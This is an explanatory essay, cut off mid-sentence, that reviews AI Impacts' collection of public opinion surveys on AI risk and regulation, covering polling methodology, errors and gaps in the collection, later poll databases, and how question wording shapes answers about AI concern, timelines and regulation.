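# AI Impacts' Collection of Public Opinion Surveys on AI Risk and Regulation

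## What AI Impacts collected and how

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI), keeps two wiki pages that gather surveys on whether the public welcomes AI, what people fear from it and what they want governments to do about it. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists 45 polls of Americans with selected results, and *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022) links to surveys from other countries. Zach Stein-Perlman, then a research analyst at the group, wrote both. AI Impacts first published the pages on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and last revised them in early 2024. Of the 45 American polls, 35 date from 2023.

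### The group and the author

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Impacts*. The group says it aims to improve understanding of the effects of human-level AI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and its intended readers include policy-makers and philanthropists. It is best known for surveying specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stein-Perlman and colleagues, reports forecasts collected from 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Earlier rounds ran in 2016 and 2022. A fourth followed in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts still listed its results as "coming soon".

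AI Impacts (2023) set up its wiki to document what it knows about "decision-relevant questions about the future of AI", and placed the polls in a branch on responses to AI. That placement suggests why the group looked at the public as well as researchers. Researchers can offer a view on when capable systems will arrive, but the forecast also depends on what voters will tolerate or demand once those systems exist, and polls are the obvious source for that.

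Stein-Perlman joined AI Impacts in 2022. In *December 2022 updates and fundraising*, Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that the staff had grown from two to seven that year, and they counted the review of US polls among the year's main outputs. By mid-2024 Stein-Perlman was writing mostly about the conduct of AI companies, through a project called AI Lab Watch. The group has since shrunk again. Its site now lists Grace as the only researcher, with two support staff, and Stein-Perlman as a past contributor. Palisade Research, another AI safety group, lists its own researcher Benjamin Weinstein-Raun as acting director of AI Impacts. Stein-Perlman's move to other work and the smaller staff probably explain much of why the collection stops where it does.

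### What a poll number means

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small sample, so its accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster found those people. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) describes the two main ways to recruit them. For a probability-based panel, the pollster draws home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a database that covers most of the population and invites the people there to join. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for answers. People invited at random can still decline or drop out. Counting refusals and dropouts at every stage, Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for a July survey on its own randomly recruited panel.

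Pollsters try to correct the resulting imbalances by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. Suppose graduates make up 50% of a sample but 35% of adults. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. Weighting corrects imbalances only in traits that the pollster measures and adjusts for. If people who enjoy new technology are more likely to join online panels than others of the same age and education, weighting by age and education leaves the answers about AI skewed.

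Pew compared three random panels and three opt-in samples with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples did much worse on some benchmarks, overstating the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points on average. Opinions about AI can't be checked against official figures, so nobody knows whether the same gap holds for them, but it is a reasonable first guess.

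The margin of error covers a narrower problem, the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample it is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share giving an answer, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for the usual 95% confidence level. For 50% of 1,000 people, p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. The square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031. A reported 50% therefore means something like 47% to 53%, and about one sample in twenty would miss even that range.

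The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the sample to 2,000 only lowers it to 2.2 points. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 within the poll. Weighting also widens the margin. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives 3.5 points for a weighted random-sample poll of 1,031 people, where the formula alone would give 3.1. That makes the poll about as precise as an unweighted one with a quarter fewer respondents.

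Strictly, none of this arithmetic applies to opt-in polls, since nobody knows the chance that a given person ends up in one. AAPOR says so, and adds that no margin of error covers badly designed questions. The largest poll in the collection was run by YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, and got 20,810 responses in April 2023. The formula would give it a margin of 0.7 points, but Pew's opt-in samples missed their benchmarks by about eight times that.

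### From survey to entry

The US page covers polls on what AI will be able to do, what effects it will have and what governments should do. Stein-Perlman left out polls on narrower topics, such as AI in hiring, and most polls on automation in general. Surveys also had to be "high-quality", but the page gives no criteria for this. It lists a few surveys whose quality AI Impacts was unsure about, including polls by the advocacy group Campaign for AI Safety and the investment firm Blumberg Capital, without giving reasons.

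Other organisations publish rules for which polls they accept. ABC News requires a random sample in nearly all cases and rejects fully opt-in internet polls as not valid or reliable enough. That rule would exclude at least the nine entries that involve YouGov, and with them much of the evidence on questions that few other pollsters were asking in 2023, so a looser standard is defensible. Leaving the standard unstated is harder to defend, because readers can't tell whether a missing poll was rejected or overlooked.

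Once in, a survey gets a line with its sponsor, date, method and number of responses, then a selection of percentages. The entry for a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling firm, is short enough to give in full, lightly reworded:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and title | Data for Progress, "Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI" |
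| Date | 24 March 2023 |
| Method and sample | Online, likely voters, 1,194 responses |
| Caution | The sponsor may have an agenda and may decide on release after seeing the results |
| Slowing AI | 56% side with a message in favour, 35% with a message against |
| New federal agency for AI | 62% for, 27% against, following a neutral description |
| Antitrust | 66% side with a message in favour, 23% with a message against |
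| Law on disclosing training data | 79% for, 11% against, following a description that favours disclosure |

The cautions are the page's best feature. Stein-Perlman flagged answers that people gave after reading arguments, and flagged sponsors with a stake in the outcome, who might publish only the results they like. Such selective publication would bias the collection even if each poll were sound. Stein-Perlman applied the same caution to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with two polls in the collection. Two entries describe the AI Policy Institute as "a pro-caution advocacy organization", but the institute's last two entries omit the label.

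Most of what the entries omit concerns method. Data for Progress's messages are missing, and "neutral" is Stein-Perlman's own judgement of a description that readers have to click through to see. The entries give no margins of error or weighting details. They use "online" for both YouGov's opt-in polls and a survey of 10,260 people on Pew's randomly recruited panel, so anyone comparing two entries first has to look up how respondents were recruited.

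### Gaps and slips

The last seven entries, from a Gallup poll of 13 September 2023 onward, have no findings. In the AI Impacts blog post *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), Stein-Perlman counted "some 28 high-quality public surveys" for the year so far, which matches the number of 2023 entries with findings. AI Impacts therefore seems to have stopped recording findings that month and only listed later surveys. The entries without findings include large polls, such as Gallup's with 5,458 responses and one by the American Psychological Association with 2,515. The total of 45 may also be one too high, since an AI Policy Institute poll from September 2023 with 1,118 responses seems to appear twice, once with findings and once without.

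AI Impacts marks most of the interpretation below the list as "quite out of date". The label is fair, since this part relies on polls from 2017 to 2021 and describes AI as "not yet a public-sphere issue". The September 2023 blog post is a better guide to how Stein-Perlman interpreted the polls after ChatGPT. Neither version covers demographic differences in much detail. The wiki page lists one obvious pattern, that graduates are somewhat more optimistic about AI, but according to the page nobody looked carefully for others.

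There are also copying errors. For a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in May 2023, the entry gives 19% who think AI text generation is good for society and 34% who think it bad, "up from 13% and 36%", but the second figure went down. This matters little, because even if the margin-of-error formula applied to these samples, a two-point change between polls of 1,000 and 1,500 people would be within chance, though the six-point rise in the first figure would not. A more serious error in the blog post overstates strong support for a six-month pause on some AI development by more than half. The post reports that 58% "strongly support" the pause in a YouGov poll of August 2023, but that figure combines the 36% who strongly support it and the 22% who somewhat support it, as listed on the wiki.

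The international page is less detailed. It lists links under headings for global, European, British, Asian, Canadian and Australian surveys but gives no results, and AI Impacts notes that the page "is not exhaustive". The Asian section has one link, to a poll by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Africa and Latin America have no heading, so any evidence about them must come from the ten or so global surveys.

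### Databases that code each question

Stein-Perlman recorded surveys, while two later projects recorded individual questions. One of them, AI SHARE, was built by the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University with partners at three other universities. It holds 1,872 questions from 218 English-language studies published between 2014 and 2023. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Coders record the sample size, countries and sampling method for each study, and the kind of AI, sector and topic for each question.

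Recording the same facts about every poll makes it possible to study the polling itself. Among the studies with usable information on sampling, only 18% used random samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. In the 189 studies of the general public, 88% of questions concern what people know or believe, and only 4% concern how they feel. A hand-made list of selected percentages lacks the consistent records needed to calculate these figures.

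AI SHARE does not replace the collection, however. Of its 189 studies, 174 are academic publications, so at most 15 come from elsewhere. Nearly all of Stein-Perlman's 45 surveys come from polling firms, news organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups, so the overlap must be small. Dreksler and colleagues also reviewed the field's findings, but they did so by hand and without the database, which had not yet been publicly released in January 2025. They cite the AI Impacts list as one of five earlier overviews and say it summarises the findings of every survey, which is true only of the first 38.

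The second project, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, is an online dashboard by the research group Ready Research. It holds 1,785 questions from 50 countries and sorts them by meaning into 37 groups, each with a pooled percentage for "agreement". The total is probably not comparable with AI SHARE's, since the dashboard seems to count one question asked in ten countries as ten. The dashboard brings together 161 questions from 37 countries on general feelings about AI, far more than a reader could compare by following links on a wiki.

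Pooling hides differences in wording, and the results depend on how the questions were sorted. One group called "General AI Regulation Support" shows 62.9% agreement, while another called "Support For General AI Regulation" shows 73%. Three groups on extinction or catastrophe come out at 28.2%, 49.2% and 54%. A figure can also rest on little evidence, since 23 of the 37 groups draw on only one or two polling organisations. Together, the groups include fewer than half of the questions. Stein-Perlman's entry for YouGov's April 2023 poll notes that YouGov first showed people an argument in favour of a six-month pause, a detail that the pooled figure of 59% for a pause leaves out.

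Pollsters seldom ask the same question twice, which limits all three projects. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and urged governments and research institutions to fund such trackers. Athena Insights has since started one, *Americans on AI*, for which the survey organisation NORC gives American adults a consistent questionnaire every two weeks.

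## What the polls show about risk, timing and regulation

In the September 2023 blog post, Stein-Perlman concluded from that year's polls that Americans were worried about AI, wanted governments to regulate it and would rather slow it down than speed it up. But they ranked it below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They also said human-level AI was about five years away, though AI Impacts warned readers not to take that answer literally. Newer polls mostly support Stein-Perlman's claims about worry and regulation. The judgement about timing is harder to assess, partly because AI has improved so much since.

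### Concern

Only questions repeated with the same wording can show whether opinion has changed, and pollsters have repeated few. The share of Americans who told Monmouth University that they worried about AI as a threat to human existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. Answers to Monmouth's other repeated questions, which AI Impacts also lists, hardly changed. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who expected it to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Fear of catastrophe seems to have grown between the two polls without a similar rise in general dislike of AI.

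Pew Research Center (2026) has a longer series, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" group was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. Pew shortened the question after 2021, but it used the short version in both December 2022 and August 2023, so wording can't explain the jump. The arrival of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though the series can't prove it.

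The flat line since 2023 is odd, given how much more capable AI has become. The question may partly explain this, because it measures which feeling is stronger but not how strong it is. Someone who was uneasy in 2023 and is alarmed now would give the same answer both times.

Answers to other repeated questions did shift recently. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University asks about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" reached 55% in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It was 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup's figure is lower at least partly because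 people can answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose. YouGov (2026) found 47% expecting negative effects on society in March, compared with 37% and 40% in two of its August 2023 polls. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys compared in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

Fear of extinction has changed less steadily. When YouGov (2023) asked in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% when YouGov asked in November, and 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It has probably risen again since then, mainly among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*,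 concern rises from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but barely changes among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's 46% was for concern that AI will end the human race. More people can agree to worry about the weaker possibility in Quinnipiac's question, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that fear has grown by more than half.

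Stein-Perlman also wrote that the optimists of 2023 were more often young, male, college-educated and Democratic. In later polls, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling partnership with NORC, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Young adults have also become more negative, and Gallup found that the share of those under 30 who said AI does "more harm than good" grew from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, well above the national figure. But in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, voters over 65 were more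 likely than those under 30 to think that the use of AI is moving too fast.

Recent polls closely agree that most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. Among Labow's respondents, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found 63% and 2% in Pew's February survey, and Fox News found about 60% and 6% among registered voters. AP-NORC and Pew both use randomly recruited panels, so this is some of the firmest evidence on American opinion about AI.

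Polls from 2023 differ too widely to show whether this 2026 finding marks a change. In March 2023, the British polling firm Public First found that only 33% of Americans wanted to slow AI development, while 39% were content with the current pace. Four months later, a poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72% wanted to slow it.

### Rank among threats and daily worry

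People can express concern about AI when a pollster asks about it but rarely think about it otherwise. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. In the same poll, 71% said they worried "only a little bit" or "not at all" in daily life about the harm AI could do to them or to society.

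Rethink Priorities repeated the worry question in early June, days after senior figures in the field endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who worried little or not at all from day to day was still 68%, so a week of headlines about extinction had made little difference.

Longer lists of dangers produced much the same order. Public First asked about seven, and 56% were worried about AI, compared with 79% for a major international war, 77% for nuclear war and 66% for climate change. Only one danger worried fewer people. In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came seventh, ahead of a global inability to have children and an alien invasion, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. AI also ranked low before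 ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 about 15 global risks, and according to AI Impacts the harmful consequences of AI came around last.

YouGov (2023) has asked Britons since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI was chosen by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, and was the only cause whose share rose over the last 15 months of that period. It was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The share of Britons who thought the government should plan for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. But the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime did not rise.

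The high American figures of 2026 come from questions about AI alone, so we can't tell from them whether AI has since overtaken climate change or pandemics as a concern. They do give some idea of which harms people have in mind. In 2023 Stein-Perlman listed misinformation, automation and loss of privacy as the public's top concerns, with losing control of AI lower down. Many people still worry about jobs and privacy. Gallup now finds that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025, and 71% of Pew's respondents in February 2026 thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

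The fear of losing control of AI is harder to dismiss than it was three years ago, when Stein-Perlman described it as "less salient." When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it.

### When people expect human-level AI

Zhang and Dafoe did the most careful early work on timing, at GovAI, a research centre then based at Oxford. They described "high-level machine intelligence" to respondents as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each, then asked how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

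To compare these answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers, GovAI fitted a curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the public's average forecast reached 50% in 2026, while the researchers' reached it in 2061. The researchers were given a stricter definition, which required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. But Americans also expected human-level AI early when GovAI tried a looser definition, "the intelligence of an average human being", on a separate sample in 2017, where the median probability was 44% by 2027.

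In July 2023, a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 54% of voters expected artificial general intelligence within five years and 24% expected it later. GovAI's earlier figure is also 54%, but the match is a coincidence. GovAI reported the probability that a typical respondent gave, while the YouGov figure is a share of respondents.

Public First asked a similar question in March 2023 and then contradicted itself about the answers. In the summary of its report, the average respondent expects human-level AI between 2023 and 2029, and 28% think it already exists. Further down, the median is 2030 to 2039 and only 21% think it exists. The full results from Public First (2023) settle part of this:

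| When an AI "as smart as a human" will first exist | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Already happened | 28% | 28% |
| 2023–2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030–2039 | 14% | 56% |
| 2040–2049 | 7% | 63% |
| 2050 or later | 10% | 73% |
| Never | 9% | 82% |
| Don't know | 17% | 99% |

So the correct figure is 28%, not 21%. Both medians are defensible. The median falls in the 2030s if "don't know" answers are counted, and just inside the 2020s if they are excluded, because 42 of the remaining 82 percentage points lie before 2030. The text with the later date may also be left over from Public First's British report, where the average answer was 2030 to 2039.

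Stein-Perlman thought that an expectation of about five years was "implausibly short given people's other attitudes". In open-ended answers, people didn't seem to expect AI to transform the world soon. They rated many other problems as more important, and most didn't think a machine would soon take their job. Answers also seemed to change with the wording. In three surveys, between 6% and 22% agreed that AI was already smarter than humans, which Stein-Perlman took as a sign that people may give an unusual number of absurd answers in AI polls.

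The argument about jobs is weak, since 45% of workers in Public First's poll thought an AI could do their job better than them within a decade. The people who thought human-level AI already existed may also have answered seriously. Public First asked which abilities would make an AI human-level, and the most popular answer, at 47%, was holding a conversation. People could choose several answers, and many also chose emotions or creativity. But anyone who cared mainly about conversation could reasonably have decided in March 2023 that ChatGPT qualified. The short timelines may therefore reflect a low standard for human-level AI as much as an expectation of fast progress.

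The public's predicted dates look far more plausible now than they did in 2023. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them in October, up from 23% in March. That is a fast rise, though still well short of almost all economically relevant tasks. Digg (2026) reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. GovAI's respondents could still be wrong about 2028, but specialists now debate dates that most of the researchers surveyed in 2016 would have thought very early.

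This doesn't refute Stein-Perlman, who was writing about what people believed, not when AI would arrive. The 2026 polls still support the sceptical reading of those beliefs. Gallup found that Americans rate AI as worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving a car and giving medical advice, and the ratings have improved by only a few points. Someone could hold that view and still expect human-level AI by 2028, but most people who give both answers have probably never compared them.

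### Support for rules and distrust of regulators

In an Ipsos poll of 1,120 adults, which AI Impacts dates to April 2023, majorities backed nine of ten possible government actions. Telling people when they are dealing with an AI system had 81% support, making companies disclose data sources and training methods had 77%, and requiring developers to hold licences or certifications had 74%. Tax breaks for responsible companies were the exception, with 40% for and 41% against. But when Ipsos asked how large a role government should have in overseeing AI, 49% chose a minor one and 38% a major one. People may have thought of labels and disclosure as minor, or they may like individual rules more than regulation in general.

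In an Ipsos poll from June 2023, 27% of respondents trusted the federal government to regulate AI and 72% didn't. Even fewer, 15%, trusted companies to develop AI responsibly, and 83% didn't.

Support for regulating AI has lasted, and so have doubts about the government's ability to do it. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. This is better evidence of support than many of the 2023 questions gave, because those mentioned no downside. Support also crosses party lines, as Stein-Perlman found in 2023. Gallup reported in 2025 that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Fox News got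 63% on a similar question, close to the 59% it had found in April 2023.

Those totals held steady, but the parties changed places. Between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys. People's answers therefore seem to depend largely on who is in charge, and less on whether they think a government could regulate AI at all.

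Distrust of regulators hasn't led most Americans to want less regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. AI companies aren't a trusted alternative to regulators, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

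People's preferences are less clear. Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that people had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI, at about 50% each, well ahead of federal and state governments. That may help explain why "independent" standards are so popular. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI. Labow found that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, more than trust either one.

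### Other countries

Europeans also want some kind of control over AI. *Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reports on an early 2023 survey of 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries. In it, 92% of Europeans and 91% of Americans agreed that AI "requires careful management".

Few people seem likely to disagree with that sentence, and the researchers caution that its wording invites agreement. The change over time is more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same. In the United States, agreement rose from 83% in 2018 to 91%, and the share who "totally agree" rose from 52% to 71%. In Europe, that share rose from 53% in 2017 to 68%, although the earlier question also covered robots.

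Countries differ more in how they feel about AI than in whether they want it managed. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its 2026 AI Monitor. According to *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons were more nervous and less excited about AI than most, as they were in 2025. Most Americans called AI's effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. Americans were also the most likely to expect AI to damage their own economy. An American poll, or a collection of only American polls, is therefore a poor guide to world opinion.

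Ipsos attributes American pessimism to a general distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is rigged for the rich. That is plausible, but experience with AI at work may also contribute. Among American workers, 49% say AI has saved them time, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries. Most Americans expect AI to hurt the job market, but American workers are less likely than workers elsewhere to expect it to replace them personally.

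## How the form of a question changes the answer

Polls about AI often differ by 20 or 30 points on what looks like the same question. The polls usually also differ in their samples, dates and earlier questions, so we can't attribute the gap to wording alone. A split-sample test isolates the effect of wording by giving random groups within one poll different versions of a question. Pollsters have run few of these tests on AI, so we can only judge the likely causes of most disagreements.

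Two polls can differ by 15 points even when people are judging the same sentence. In mid-2023, three polls covered the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) one-sentence statement on extinction risk. AI Impacts lists 55% agreement in a YouGov poll in early June, 59% in a Rethink Priorities poll a few days earlier, and 70% in a July poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute.

### Percentages and lists of options

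In March 2023 Public First asked Americans for the risk that advanced AI "causes humanity to go extinct in the next hundred years". Respondents chose from a list:

| Risk of extinction | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 57% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 64% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% | 71% |
| Don't know | 28% | 99% |

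Among the 71% of respondents who gave a figure, the median answer was "1 in 100", or 1%. Public First's report gives the share who saw at least a 10% risk as 19% in one place and 26% in another. The table supports 26% of all respondents, or 37% of those who gave a figure.

Rethink Priorities (2023) instead asked people in June for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. One set of answers can produce all three figures. If ten people say 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 90, the most common answer is 1, the median is 15, halfway between 10 and 20, and the four highest answers pull the mean up to 26. A headline could accurately report any of the three, so Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution.

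The different time spans can't explain why one median is 15 times the other. Public First's median was the lower one, but its period was about 23 years longer, which should have made the median higher. In April, when Rethink Priorities asked the same people about two periods, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% thought so within 50.

The answer scale is a better explanation, and it probably accounts for most of the gap between the medians. Half of Public First's options were 1% or lower, and people often take a list as a hint about which answers are reasonable. Someone who thought the risk was 4% had to choose between 1% and 10%. Asking for a percentage probably has the opposite bias, because 10 and 50 come to mind more easily than 0.01, so neither median should be quoted as the public's forecast. The polls also disagree less than their medians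 suggest, since at least half of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave 15% or more and 37% of Public First's gave 10% or more.

### Definitions

Monmouth University (2023) told people in January that AI was "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". It then asked what would happen to society if scientists "really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". 9% expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description, and 48% expected more good, 31% expected more harm, and 19% expected equal amounts.

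Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, suggested that Monmouth's results were unusually negative either because its definition was "relatively scary" or because the public had recently become more pessimistic. The second explanation doesn't fit, because answers to Monmouth's question had hardly changed since 2015. Another pollster asked the question in 1987, when 20% expected more good than harm and 39% expected more harm than good.

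The definition is a reasonable suspect, but the two polls differed in several other ways:

- Monmouth's interviewers telephoned a random sample, while Rethink Priorities used volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.
- Rethink Priorities offered more grades of good and harm, which gave people with a slight preference somewhere to go other than the middle.
- OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two polls.
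- Monmouth had 805 respondents and Rethink Priorities 2,444, though Monmouth's margin of error of 5.7 points is far too small to explain a gap of 39.

The grades alone can't account for the reversal. Monmouth's middle group was 27 points larger, but even if those extra 27 points had all gone to "more good", Monmouth would have found 36% expecting more good and 41% expecting more harm. The samples probably matter too. When asked in almost the same words whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, 55% of Monmouth's respondents were in favor, compared with 70% of Rethink Priorities'.

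A recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it much by itself. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used phrases such as "how they think", while others described the same facts in mechanical terms. The researchers compared readers' answers before and after on 13 measures, including AI's overall effect on society. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But 97 people who read articles about AI's dangers came away with a clearly worse view of its effect on society.

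Even so, Monmouth's definition may well have reduced support for AI somewhat. Hou and colleagues described the same subject in different ways, whereas someone who hears about computers that "think for themselves" may imagine a different machine from the one in their phone. But there is little evidence that the definition explains most of the 39 points.

### Middle answers

Two 2023 polls show most clearly how leaving out a middle answer can change the result. In Public First's March poll, 33% wanted to slow AI down, 39% chose to continue at "around the same pace as we do now", 11% chose to accelerate, and 16% were unsure. The AI Policy Institute's July poll offered only slowing down or developing AI "more quickly", and 72% chose the former and 12% the latter.

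Support for speeding up is almost the same in both polls. If everyone in Public First's poll who liked the current pace had chosen slowing down instead, support for slowing down would have been 72%, exactly as in the second poll. The polls were four months apart and the second covered only voters, so the lack of a current-pace option in the second poll may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains most of it. Both polls show far more people want to slow AI than to speed it up, but only the second shows a majority for slowing it.

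Even within the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for slowing down varied widely:

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "Go slowly and deliberately" rather than speed up, after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |
| Slow down rather than develop "more quickly" | 72% | 12% |
| A good thing if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% |
| A "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

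These questions differ in what they propose as well as in how they are worded. Hardly anyone objects to being deliberate, but a legal ban on some research has obvious drawbacks, so fewer people support it. An advocate who wants to report high support can get it by asking the vaguest version of the question.

A middle option can also draw more people from one side than from the other, as Gallup's "equal amounts" of harm and good seems to have done in 2026. Gallup found 39% answering "more harm", compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll. The positive answers differed far more in proportion, at 9% for Gallup and 34% for Quinnipiac, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). Many people who choose "good" when they have to pick a side therefore seem to hold that view only mildly. Quinnipiac's focus on day-to-day life may also have made its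 answers more positive.

Similar problems affect polls about a federal AI agency. All five of these are from 2023:

| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | FDA-style agency | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Public First, March | New FDA-style agency, rated from 1 to 7 | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Data for Progress, March | Dedicated agency, after a description | 62% | 27% | 11% |
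| Rethink Priorities, April | FDA-style agency | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Federal agency | 56% | 14% | 30% |

Monmouth and the AI Policy Institute found almost the same support, but Monmouth's results suggest a divided country, while the AI Policy Institute found four supporters for every opponent. Much of the difference comes from how many people didn't take a side. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, which probably pushed some doubtful respondents into opposition. The ratio of supporters to opponents is therefore a poor way to compare these polls. The share in favour is safer, and it was at least 50% in all five.

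### Added arguments

In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing some large AI systems. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 Americans about the letter and the signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% were in favour and 13% against. AI Impacts cautions that respondents had just read a message in favour of the pause.

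YouGov tested that concern between 7 and 11 April. It divided 1,000 people at random among three versions of the question:

| Version | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Original wording, with the letter's fears | 61% | 19% |
| The letter's fears and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The test was too small to establish that. Each group had about 333 people, and with support near 60% the margin of error for the difference between two groups is

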